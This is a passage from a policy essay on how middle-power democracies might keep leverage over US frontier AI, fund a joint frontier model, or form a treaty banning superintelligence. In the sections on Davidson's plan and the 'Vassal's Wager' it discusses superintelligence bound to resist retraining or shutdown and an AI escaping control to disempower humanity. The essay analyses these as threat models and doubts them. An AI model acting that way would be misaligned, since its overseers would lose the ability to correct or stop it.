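Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from a more extreme forecast. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, and imagines the United States growing until it produces, for example, 99% of the world's output. In the first stage of his 2026 plan, middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI improves rapidly. In the second, they use that leverage to get an assurance that superintelligence will refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. He thinks success at either stage would be enough.

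The first stage depends mainly on access to frontier AI. Davidson wants middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get and on comparable access for their armed forces. Access could keep them prosperous indefinitely if most of the gains from AI went to the owners of whatever AI needs to be useful, such as factories, skilled labor and trusted brands, and if most of those assets stayed outside the United States.

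Both conditions could fail. Competition between AI developers would keep prices down, but a single company with a large lead could charge far more. Manufacturing could also shift to the United States, since an American government that feared dependence on Japanese robot makers could subsidise American ones. Davidson's advice to build factories, robots, batteries and solar panels is sensible under most forecasts, because a country would benefit from them even if AI progress slowed.

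Davidson suggests that middle powers secure access by hosting data centres, adopting AI widely, buying large stakes in AI companies once they go public, and supporting American foreign policy. He also thinks they should make a switch to China credible. If Washington refused them frontier AI and Beijing offered it, they could sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Davidson admits that this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable.

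Davidson also proposes that allies later demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if the United States withdrew access. The switches would make a deal harder to break, but using one would be close to an act of war, and a threat to use one would be hard to believe unless the country making it could survive the response. He advises countries to keep their nuclear deterrents as leverage for the second stage. Of the states he has in mind, only Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and Britain draws its missiles from a stock it shares with the United States.

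### The leverage, item by item

A threat is useful if the United States would feel it soon, could not easily replace what it lost, and could not retaliate with greater harm. No item below fully meets all three tests, and the timings are rough.

| | Who controls it | How soon the US would feel a cut | Could the US replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | The Dutch government, through export licences; US rules reach some equipment | A year or more for new machines; sooner if ASML stopped repairs | Not for many years |
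| Taiwanese chips | Taiwan's government and TSMC | Weeks to months | Partly, as plants in Arizona expand |
| South Korean memory | South Korea's government, SK Hynix and Samsung | Weeks to months | Partly, from the American firm Micron |
| Japanese materials | Japan's government and specialist firms | Months, as stocks run out | Gradually |
| Data-centre sites | National and local authorities | Years for refused sites; quickly for existing ones | Mostly, at home or in the Gulf |
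| Markets | The EU and national governments | Months, once a law is in force | Partly, from domestic sales |
| Investment | Pension funds, sovereign funds and private investors | Slowly | Mostly, from other investors |

The Netherlands controls the item that is hardest to replace, because no other company makes extreme-ultraviolet machines like ASML's. But ASML sells most of them to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, so a ban aimed at American AI would hurt those two middle powers first. Machines already installed would also keep working. The United States could retaliate by withholding components, since ASML makes the machines' light sources in California. Brookings notes that American rules also cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. Leicht has called Dutch limits on ASML's exports a "desperation move" that might conflict with the country's own economic interests.

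Taiwan could do the most immediate damage, because Nvidia needs a steady supply of chips from TSMC, but it is also the least able to make the threat. It relies on American weapons and support against China, which claims the island, so it cannot credibly offer to sell its best chips to Beijing instead. Taiwan will therefore probably use its importance to chip production to seek American protection rather than to threaten Washington.

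South Korea is in a similar position on defence, since it hosts American troops, and Washington could also impose tariffs on its large export trade. South Korea's memory chips would still be hard to replace, because Micron could not quickly make up for the loss of both Korean producers. Seoul might gain more by asking for something modest, such as commercial access to each new model on the day American companies get it, than by threatening to stop all shipments.

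Japan has tested this kind of leverage. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, it tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The companies kept producing, while the South Korean government funded domestic alternatives and firms looked for other suppliers. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. In a dispute over AI, a partial restriction would likewise give the other side time to reduce its dependence. A complete ban would do more damage, but Japanese materials also go to chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea, and Japan would risk its alliance with the United States.

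Data-centre sites seem more useful as an offer than as a threat. Developers are short of computing power, and a country with spare electricity can host data centres in return for guaranteed access to models. Leicht advises governments to sign such deals with companies rather than with Washington, because a company that has invested billions in Norway will lobby against an order that cuts Norway off. Davidson adds that foreign sites would strengthen developers in their own disputes with the US government. Anthropic negotiated hard to restore access after the June order, which supports the idea that companies can be useful allies. A government that seized an American data centre to punish Washington might get no new models to run in it and no further foreign investment.

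Closing a market would reduce developers' revenue. Leicht thinks the American market alone might sustain AI progress, though with less ambitious investment. A country that closed its market would also lose access to the models it wanted, and the United States could respond with tariffs on unrelated goods.

Investment gives even less control. A fund that owned a tenth of Anthropic could not have kept Fable running in June, and if it sold its shares in protest, other investors would buy them. Large holdings would still let a country share in AI's profits, which would help with the tax problem that Leicht and Ball describe.

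The United States can apply pressure faster than middle powers can. It cut off Fable within hours, while a Dutch ban on new machines might take more than a year to reduce the supply of chips. The countries with the strongest leverage also depend heavily on American protection. They would have more leverage together, since the United States would find it hard to punish the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea at once without damaging its own chip supply. But each would have to trust the others not to accept a separate American offer. Chatham House recommends that middle powers become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, which makes sense for a country with the right industry but takes many years.

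Leverage can also work without a public threat. If American officials know that a cut-off would endanger their own supplies, they may never attempt one. The Fable order shows a limit to this deterrence, because officials imposed it even though American AI depended on Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies. But no ally had made supplies conditional on access to models, so Washington had no particular reason to expect a response.

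### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States is also organising its suppliers. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and computing, and to reduce its members' dependence on China. Membership appeals to Japan and South Korea because it offers American investment and closer ties with their largest security partner.

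Membership both strengthens and weakens their leverage. Suppliers that meet regularly could ask together for guaranteed access to frontier models, and trading chips for access would fit the initiative's purpose. But a member that threatened to withhold chips would undermine an arrangement it had joined to keep them in supply. Japan and South Korea had both joined before June 2026, yet the Fable order made no exception for their citizens, so any guarantee of access would have to be a separate commitment, ideally one that limited what the Commerce Department could do.

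AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes a future in which great powers offer exclusive access to AI in return for resources and manufacturing capacity. An exclusive deal would suit a country that trusted its supplier, but it would remove the option of switching to another, which much of Davidson's first stage depends on.

China's rival offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presents it as a way to coordinate AI governance and share the technology more widely, especially with developing countries. Joining could give a middle-power democracy a voice in Chinese-led discussions and remind Washington that alternatives exist. But membership does not guarantee access to a frontier model during a crisis, and Davidson's fallback requires that guarantee.

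Dependence on China would carry similar risks. Leicht asks whether Chinese companies would keep publishing powerful models once other countries relied on them, and thinks some have already begun to pull back. He also fears that a country that waited too long might accept Chinese AI infrastructure on ruinous terms, as some governments did with construction loans under the Belt and Road Initiative. Leicht thinks America should remain the preferred supplier, but accepts that some countries will gain from playing the two powers off against each other. Such a country would need to be able to switch its public services from one side's models to the other's.

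### Davidson's second stage: an assurance from superintelligence

Davidson's fallback is for middle powers that are running out of leverage. If the United States seemed likely to dominate every other country, they would first ask it to slow down or pause. They would also demand that American superintelligence refuse to attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty. Their economies might become tiny compared with America's, but their citizens could be rich in absolute terms and free from American control.

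He thinks the United States might accept because it would give up little that it wants. It could still grow rich and defend itself, and would lose only the ability to take control of other nations. In return, those nations would cooperate economically and would not attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

Even then, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as interference. An invasion clearly would, but it is less clear whether the AI should refuse to help with tariffs, pressure over a military base, or another order like the one on Fable. A narrow rule would permit most of the coercion that middle powers fear, while a broad one would stop an elected American government from carrying out much of its ordinary foreign policy. Davidson also considers training superintelligence to ensure that other countries keep equal access to frontier AI, which would protect them better but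 require a larger American concession.

Davidson himself doubts that such an assurance could bind anyone. The US government could retrain the AI, switch it off, train a stronger one, change the law or send soldiers to destroy the data centres. A binding promise would have to survive all of these, so the United States would have to hand military and political power to AI permanently. Davidson writes that this might be deeply unpopular and seem insane to Americans. It would also endanger the countries it was meant to protect, because no government could correct a mistake that developers had made in training.

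Verification is just as difficult. Inspectors might one day confirm how a company trained a model, but they would also need to know whether any combination of people and other AI systems could later overpower it. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. He thinks that, realistically, AI that refuses to crush other countries would take on control gradually, with no clear moment after which humans could not take it back. A middle power would then never know when it could safely give up its remaining leverage, and Americans might not notice when they had lost the ability to change their minds.

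Davidson wants middle powers to start with smaller demands now, because their leverage will shrink as the United States moves ahead. They could ask Washington to disclose its specifications for how powerful AI in its government should behave, and argue that military AI should obey international law. Washington could break such commitments much more easily than the assurance he ultimately wants, but they would give allies something to check if public institutes could test whether the models follow their specifications. Such testing would require the kind of early access that Britain lost for 17 days in September.

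## Building frontier models together

A country that imports frontier AI depends on the US government's decisions, whatever its contracts say. Some analysts therefore want middle-power democracies to pool their money and train their own frontier model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argued that a partnership of "bridge powers" could do this, and that their sovereignty and security required it. Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) reached a similar conclusion within days of the Fable 5 order, but only if three premises hold: frontier models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, allies cannot rely on American models, and older or open-weight models are too weak to fill the gap. If all three hold, he argues, a state either owns a frontier model or is at the mercy of those who do.

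### The premises and their critics

Leicht's case for a decisive advantage is mostly about time. In a June interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, he asked what a country could do if it made every discovery a few months before its rivals. For now it may not be able to do much, because a new material takes about two years to get into production whoever finds it first. But if AI also speeds up testing and manufacturing, the leader can use each better product to improve the next one and stay ahead in every round. It could also patent discoveries first. Leicht describes this mechanism but has no measurements of it. The size of the advantage depends on how quickly factories and laboratories change, as well as on the models.

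The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) rejects this premise in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*. She disputes that frontier models are the source of all the value in AI, and complains that the evidence against small, specialised models comes from frontier developers. But she accepts the second premise, arguing that if European manufacturers built their industrial AI on American models, Europe's dependence would spread from cloud computing into its factories. She wants Europe to build its own "stack", the layers of hardware, computing services and software that AI runs on. Her position supports heavy European investment without a race to the frontier.

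Leicht bases the second premise, that American access is unreliable, on how Washington makes decisions. He describes an administration that acts on personal loyalties and short-term domestic concerns while Congress is deadlocked, and concludes that no economic interest can bind it. His main example is the Fable 5 order, but it supports the premise less than the essay suggests. A few days later, he told 80,000 Hours that the episode was a "red herring" for questions of equal access because American customers had lost the model too.

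*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* proposes much the same bargain as Davidson's plan. It starts from an extreme version of the first premise but treats reliable access as something allies can earn by helping the United States beat China. *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj's reply to Leicht, also argues that allies should try to secure access before they give up on it. It adds that AI may yet split into specialised models and hardware, in which case betting on the frontier would be an expensive mistake.

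Critics of the third premise can point to AISI's finding that recent open-weight models trailed closed ones by only four to seven months on cyber tasks. Brookings notes that anyone can obtain near-frontier Chinese models at very low cost, which weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* adds that governments have often not decided which uses require frontier models and which can rely on "good enough" AI.

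Leicht replies that a "fast follower" can mean two things. One is a developer that works independently but more slowly, which costs nearly as much as leading and never produces a model that anyone prefers. The other is a developer that copies the leaders, often through distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. This works only while the leaders make their models available. Neither kind helps a country that fears what a rival could do with a lead of a few months. The third premise therefore depends heavily on the first, because open models are a reasonable substitute if a few months matter little, but there is almost no substitute if they matter a great deal.

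*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, treats these questions as two variables: the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Leicht's premises fit best in the paper's "Chokepoint World" scenario, where progress is fast and the gap is large. In that scenario, developers have learned to prevent distillation and protect their methods, and the US government has both the means and the motive to restrict the best systems.

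Even in that scenario, Winter-Levy and his co-authors suggest that the best bet for some middle powers may be a strong position in the AI supply chain. This is an objection to the logic of Leicht's argument, though he writes that nobody contests it. A country can badly need a frontier model and still be wise not to try building one, if it would probably fail.

### Where existing developers stand

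A coalition would start with few of the resources it needs. Leicht argues that Europe lacks both a frontier developer and the computing power to train a frontier model. Mistral and Canada's Cohere both fall short of the frontier on Schwab and colleagues' compute test.

Mistral now also sells computing capacity in Europe and hosts other developers' models as well as its own. Brookings calls this expansion France's most consequential contribution, but also sees it as a sign of the pressure on any company that tries to be Europe's champion alone.

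South Korea's government supports domestic consortia that compete with one another in the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project. According to the country's science ministry, Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. Brookings judges that they are not as good as the best American and Chinese systems, but finds the results striking for the resources involved.

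Japan's most ambitious effort, Noetra, is developing models for robots, factories, transport and health care rather than a frontier model. The venture has investment from 44 companies and organisations, and its research programme includes Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda. It expects to have a model that handles several kinds of data around fiscal year 2028 and a robotics model around 2030. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Leicht thinks a frontier project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's earlier Blackwell chips, more than a hundred times as many.

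These companies would bring useful people and customers to a joint project, but merging them would not produce a frontier developer. Leicht instead wants the coalition to start a new organisation at full size and give no money to existing institutions.

### What $500 billion would buy

In the interview, which Reed recorded on 19 June, Leicht estimated that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years, a figure he called an educated guess. The money would pay for chips, data centres, and the very high salaries needed to hire engineers away from frontier developers.

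The organisation would be a company structured like an existing frontier developer, because Leicht thinks this is the only structure known to work. Each member government would appoint a "czar" who understood the technology. The czars would explain the governments' wishes to the company's board and the company's work to the governments, and would otherwise leave the engineers alone. Members would pay their full contributions on the first day and could not get them back, so that no member could gain by leaving.

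This arrangement gives the people paying for the project little control over it. If a newly elected parliament disliked how the company handled a dangerous model, it could complain only through one czar and could not withhold funding. Leicht has good reason for this design, since a company that needed several cabinets to approve each decision would fall behind. But people who want a joint project to give voters more control over AI would need to add a way for the members' parliaments to stop it.

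In the essay Leicht says which countries he would invite and which he expects to come:

| | Main contribution | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Money and industry | Founding member |
| Canada | Technical talent; sites for data centres | Founding member |
| Australia | Sites for data centres | Founding member |
| United Kingdom | Technical talent; a capable state | Invited, but may prefer its own deal with Washington |
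| Japan and South Korea | Money; positions in the chip supply chain | Invited, but may prefer their own deals with Washington |
| Norway | Sites for data centres | Offered cooperation |

He would also offer cooperation to Switzerland and New Zealand. In the interview, he added New Zealand to the founding group and described Taiwan as a desirable but barely realistic member.

The countries most likely to stay out have much of what the project needs, including Britain's experienced engineers, Japan's chipmaking materials and South Korea's memory chips. A founding group of the EU, Canada and Australia would have plenty of money and one strong source of leverage, ASML.

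### Whether the coalition could afford it

Spread evenly, $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year. Brookings expected five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, an average of about $140 billion each. The project would have under a fifth of their combined budget, but it could put everything into one model, while the companies spend much of their money on computing for customers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes a similar point about China, arguing that a country's total stock of chips matters less than whether it can concentrate enough of them in one laboratory.

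The burden on taxpayers depends on which countries join. Brookings says the EU's public purchasing, about €2 trillion a year, is 13.6% of its GDP. That implies a GDP of about €14.7 trillion, or $17 trillion at Brookings's exchange rate. The other GDP figures below are rounded to about $2 trillion each for Canada and Australia, and $10 trillion for Britain, Japan and South Korea combined.

| Coalition | Approximate combined GDP | $125 billion as a share |
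|---|---|---|
| EU alone | $17 trillion | 0.7% |
| EU, Canada and Australia | $21 trillion | 0.6% |
| The same, with Britain, Japan and South Korea | $31 trillion | 0.4% |

The implied figure for the EU looks low for 2026, and a larger one would reduce all three shares. Leicht is right that the sum is not absurd for a group of rich countries, but it is very large by the standards of European AI policy. If the three founding members divided the cost by GDP, the EU would owe about $400 billion, more than thirty times the public money on offer for its gigafactories.

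Leicht considers private capital markets outside the United States too shallow, so the money would also have to come from governments. Brookings suggests a European Strategic AI Bond for a different plan, but the difficulties it lists would apply here too. Opponents would probably challenge the legal basis for common borrowing in court, and repayment of the EU's pandemic debt begins in 2028.

Finance ministers would also ask what they were getting for their money. A successful project could sell its model to governments and to companies that distrust American suppliers, but Leicht doubts that Europe would be good at selling software. He would present the model as a strategic asset, like an aircraft carrier, which nobody expects to make a profit. The comparison is only partly fair, because a carrier serves for decades, whereas a frontier model needs a successor within months. After four years,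 the coalition would have to keep paying or its model would fall behind.

### Why Leicht still prefers adoption

The moonshot seems to contradict Leicht and Ball's February paper, in which they advised middle powers to leave the frontier race and concentrate on using AI well. In an earlier essay, Leicht called model development a low-margin, winner-takes-all part of the AI business and warned against building domestic models regardless of the drawbacks.

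*The Moonshot* still describes secure access deals and mutual dependence with the United States as the best available course, and Leicht expects some readers to take his plan as proof that a joint project could never work. He told 80,000 Hours that he was not yet persuaded a joint project was right. He would change his mind if governments really wanted the project and Washington either rejected or blocked deals that trade data-centre capacity for access, or stopped chips from reaching even allied data centres. By October, according to Caffarra, he was proposing closer integration between European manufacturers and American frontier developers.

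The moonshot is therefore a fallback, but Leicht expects its price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, because chips will be harder to buy and the leaders will be further ahead. A government that waits to see whether adoption works may no longer be able to afford the moonshot if it doesn't.

### Chips, power and people

Chips are the hardest input to secure. CSIS estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, by the end of 2025. Three million Nvidia Blackwell chips would equal about a fifth of that number. If each did the work of two H100s, they would have made up about a third of the world's computing stock at that time. The stock more than triples each year, so the same three million chips would be only about a tenth of the total by the end of 2026. Other buyers have usually reserved new chips already.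 CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of computing, and new factories take years to build.

Leicht thinks Nvidia would like another large customer, and that the coalition could buy out existing contracts if it paid enough. The US government is the greater problem. Europe can't use the argument some American officials make for selling chips to China, that China would otherwise develop its own, because Europe would just go without. An administration that withdrew Fable for fear of its cyber abilities would also have little reason to help foreigners build an equivalent beyond its control.

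He proposes a trade in which the coalition would keep supplying chipmaking equipment exclusively to the American side and in return could buy some of the finished chips. The coalition could threaten to limit the supply of equipment or, in the extreme, to sell some to China. guywj is sceptical of the Dutch part of this plan, because ASML's monopoly has so far brought the Netherlands more American pressure and very little influence. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who led policy work at AISI, interviewed former American and Dutch officials to find out whether a position like ASML's gives a country leverage at all.

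Leicht also hopes that U.S. officials will not take the project seriously until the chips have arrived, which is hard to reconcile with his $500 billion budget. To raise that much, ministers would have to persuade several parliaments that the project could match the best American developers, and U.S. officials would hear those arguments too.

Electricity is a more ordinary obstacle. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 3 million chips need six gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of data centres and found that the time it takes to get power matters more than energy prices or taxes. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime. At the same rate, a six-gigawatt project would lose more than $30 billion, though if it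 wasn't selling computing time, the main harm would be falling behind. Leicht's benchmark for a large data centre is 18 to 24 months. Australia, Canada and Norway could be attractive places to build, but each would have to approve permits and grid connections unusually fast.

Money can attract researchers, but they would also need coding agents, AI systems that write and test software. Engineers at frontier developers now rely on these agents, and the best ones are American. A team in Paris without them would work more slowly than its competitors, and the gap would widen as those competitors improved their internal tools. Leicht proposes buying access for as long as anyone will sell it, while building a replacement. Chinese open-weight agents are his second choice.

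Rich American companies have struggled, which suggests that even all this may not be enough. Leicht notes that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic, and that Meta's laboratory has suffered from internal conflict. The Oxford blueprint gave a more hopeful forecast, in which existing and planned computing capacity would suffice for frontier models in the next few years. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative added that keeping up with the leaders would probably take significantly more investment. A coalition might therefore produce one frontier model but fail to produce the next.

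### Speed and American retaliation

European institutions have been slow even with much smaller sums. The European Commission announced its InvestAI programme in February 2025 and invited bids for gigafactories almost eighteen months later. Brookings expects the first gigafactory to start operating around mid-2028. At Leicht's rate, a similar delay to the joint project would add $300 billion to its cost.

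The United States could also punish members in areas unrelated to AI. Leicht mentions tariffs, intelligence sharing and support for Ukraine, and admits that no clever AI policy can protect Europe against such measures. Brookings also mentions licence conditions on advanced chips and stricter terms in cloud contracts. Washington could also offer countries rewards for staying out, such as new data centres and an exemption from export controls for Britain.

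In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica. According to Brookings, the draft says recipients cannot sign the Pax Silica declaration and also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The target was evidently China's rival organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint project to build frontier models. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

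In November, Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea signed a further declaration under Pax Silica, promising to protect sensitive AI technology from hostile actors. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reported that an American official expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to follow. Signing doesn't prevent a country from building its own models, and a source warned the newspaper against reading too much into the text. Still, Australia is one of Leicht's three founding members, and five months after the Fable order it was moving closer to Washington.

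### Cheaper designs

guywj would begin with the coalition and postpone the model. Members would combine their leverage over the chip supply chain with Canadian and Norwegian energy, and bargain together for access to American models. The United States might pick off members one by one, but it could do the same to the moonshot. If the coalition collapsed, its members would have learned this without spending $500 billion, and if it survived, they could use the same organisation to build a model later. This is a sensible order of events unless Leicht is right about the rising price, in which case a year of bargaining would cost another $200 billion.

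ECFR proposes a club whose members would fund joint research into alternatives to today's models, including AI for robots, in the hope of a breakthrough that makes frontier AI cheaper. France and Germany began something similar in November 2025 with their Frontier AI Initiative, which seeks money and the support of 30 leading researchers. Under ECFR's proposal, the EU would share its gigafactories with other members in return for a contribution and access to their computers.

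Researching new methods is much cheaper than copying American ones, but it works only if the American methods reach a limit or someone finds a better one. ECFR concedes that a new approach would still have to improve with scale, so a successful club would eventually need large amounts of computing power too. If American developers heard of the breakthrough, they could apply it sooner on their much larger supply of chips. Leicht objects to the timing, because he expects such research to produce results only after American companies have deployed superintelligence.

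The Brookings proposal would focus on critical and regulated uses of AI, such as hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence. Buyers there care about who controls a system and which country's law applies to it, and may refuse a Chinese product at any price. This matters because China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024, and middle powers could not compete with it on cost. Members would share large training runs and computing centres but keep control of their own applications. Members that contributed more would get more access, and a supermajority would approve major spending so that no single country could block it.

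The Brookings plan would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, the same order of magnitude as the moonshot, because it includes energy, chips and the adaptation of industry. Its advantage is that it has customers, since governments could commit part of their existing purchasing budgets and companies could borrow against those orders. It would also leave hospitals and factories with something useful even if the members never caught up with the frontier. But it would not protect members from a decisive advantage held by someone else, so it suits governments that doubt Leicht's first premise.

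Advocates of joint development often cite Airbus and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. The investor Anirudh Suri uses both in Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* to argue for partnerships such as one between India, France and Japan, whose researchers and start-ups would share a reserve of computing power.

Airbus shows that governments can merge national efforts into a company that breaks an American monopoly. Brookings attributes Airbus's success to a balance sheet, clear responsibility for delivery and binding orders from airlines, and contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that produced standards but no competitor to the American companies. The analogy with a joint AI project fails because Airbus needed about three decades to catch up with Boeing, and airliners stay in production for years, whereas an AI model released two years late is several generations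 behind. Airbus also didn't depend on Boeing for the tools its engineers used every day, while the joint project would depend on American AI companies for such tools.

CERN shows that countries will share the cost of an instrument none could afford alone. But it publishes its results, and its members lose nothing when others learn them. A frontier model has commercial and military value that its owners would want to protect, and they would argue over who could use it and for what. CERN is also not in a race, because a collider that opens late can still study the same physics. The analogy fits ECFR's open research better than it fits a project to match OpenAI or Anthropic.

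Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a project that includes the United States. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of work. A coalition of democracies would be more legitimate than a project run by the US government alone, and would do more to limit the power of any one country. American membership would also remove most of the obstacles to getting chips and much of the reason for retaliation. But middle powers can't create such a project by themselves, because it requires Washington to share control that it now has.

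The Brookings plan is the closest to what European leaders have begun. At a summit in Paris on 2 December 2026, Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens agreed to cooperate on industrial AI. Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) reports that ASML and Mistral will develop European computing capacity for advanced models, and that other companies in the group will set up centres to design chips for cars, aircraft and robots. Another 80 companies presented about thirty projects worth more than €3 billion in total, less than 3% of what the moonshot would spend in a year.

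The French presidency says the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030–2035. According to Libnanews' *IA industrielle*, the participants have not published a breakdown of the investment behind that estimate. They also announced a separate research laboratory, EFAI. Before they meet again in Sweden, they have to choose the first projects, divide the costs and find customers.

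## A coalition to prevent superintelligence

A joint frontier model would add one more competitor to the race. Conjecture, an AI company in London, and the campaign group ControlAI want middle powers to stop the race instead. Their paper, *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a treaty whose members would agree not to build superintelligence and then put increasing pressure on every other country to do the same. The first members would need no help from the United States or China. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

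### The "Vassal's Wager"

The case for the treaty rests on an earlier paper by the same team, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). The paper assumes that AI will one day do most AI research. The country with the best AI would then also improve its AI fastest, so its lead could only grow. Eventually it would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other country. The team expects a race for that advantage to end in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world permanently, a superpower's AI escapes control and kills or disempowers everyone, or a rival that sees it is losing attacks first and starts a major war.

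A middle power that can't win such a race might make what the team calls the "Vassal's Wager". It allies itself with one superpower and hopes that this superpower will build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rival and then respect its ally's sovereignty. The wager succeeds only if all four happen. If each had an independent 70% chance, the wager would succeed less than one time in four. The 70% figure is only an illustration, as the team gives no such probabilities.

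The team argues that the wager is bad whether or not the patron keeps control of the AI. If the patron loses control, people in allied countries die or lose power along with everyone else. If it keeps control, its allies have no recourse against what it does.

The second half of this argument is weaker than the first, because a country without recourse may still be treated well. Iceland has no army and could not stop an American invasion today, yet it is independent. The team could answer that the United States still needs allies, trade and bases, and that superintelligence might remove those needs. Chatham House considers alignment with a superpower the most rational option for some states, such as those with acute security threats or little technical capacity. It calls the Emirates a valued partner of the United States, "not a vassal state". But its examples concern today's AI, for which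 the superpower still wants its partners' money.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar view of the race from the American side. It argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also make racing self-defeating, because it would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. This supports the team's reasoning but not its main premise, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, because both papers assume it. If AI progress levels off before superintelligence, the wager looks much more like an ordinary alliance.

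### What members would give up

The treaty needs rules on what counts as dangerous development and a way to check them. Conjecture and ControlAI suggest a framework like the one in a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits, which they describe as best guesses:

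| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring; approved techniques only |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Unrestricted by compute |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in a monitored facility |

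People could keep using existing models, but the ceiling on training compute for new ones is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so no member could train another like it. Members would also have to abandon any plan for a joint frontier model.

The limits on chips and training work together. Sixteen H100s can in theory perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At half that speed, they would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations, by which time inspectors or informants might have noticed. But they would pass 10^22 in about two weeks, so a small hidden cluster could still do some training that should be monitored.

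Limits on compute alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as researchers find better methods. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 operations now would need 10^24 in about two years. Members would therefore also have to ban research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect. The draft allows narrow applications such as self-driving cars. To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

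To monitor the chips, inspectors would start with continuous physical access to data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the question of whether anyone could verify such an agreement and, if so, whether states would accept the monitoring. Proposals for international control of atomic energy, such as the American Baruch Plan of 1946, faced some of the same obstacles. Chips are at least expensive and specialised, which makes them easier to track.

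A middle-power coalition's inspectors could not enter American or Chinese data centres until those countries joined, a problem that MIRI's design avoids. The inspectors could confirm that Canada was keeping its promise, but the coalition would have to rely on spies, satellite images, leaks and company announcements to judge whether an American developer had exceeded the coalition's limits.

### How pressure and membership would grow

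Members would begin by controlling exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restricting imports of AI services from them. The import restrictions would be painful while the United States remained outside, and a government could hardly combine them with Leicht and Ball's adoption strategy.

If a country outside the agreement pursued more dangerous research, members would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally cut it off from their economies altogether. Each step would correspond to a red line published in advance, and members would take it together. This would spread any retaliation among them and let outsiders know what to expect.

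The final step is to allow force in extreme cases. Members would recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them claim a right of self-defence. Other states would not have to accept that claim. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers already disagree about whether this covers imminent attacks, and applying it to a training run would stretch the idea much further.

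These measures would begin only once the signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Early signatories could therefore declare their willingness without provoking Washington or bearing the full burden while the group was still weak. Rich democracies would find the population threshold harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea have at least a quarter of the world's GDP but only about 9% of its people. They would need India, or a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, to join them. None of those five countries signed even the milder Call for Control.

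After that, Conjecture and ControlAI expect the coalition to grow because each new member makes joining more attractive and staying out more harmful. Eventually, one superpower could badly damage the other by joining, since the last one outside would be isolated from nearly everyone. Both would then prefer stopping to racing. The mechanism is plausible if both governments value trade more than winning. It fails if one of them believes that victory is near and would make up for any lost trade, which is why Conjecture and ControlAI stress that the coalition must form early.

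### Two designs with different first movers

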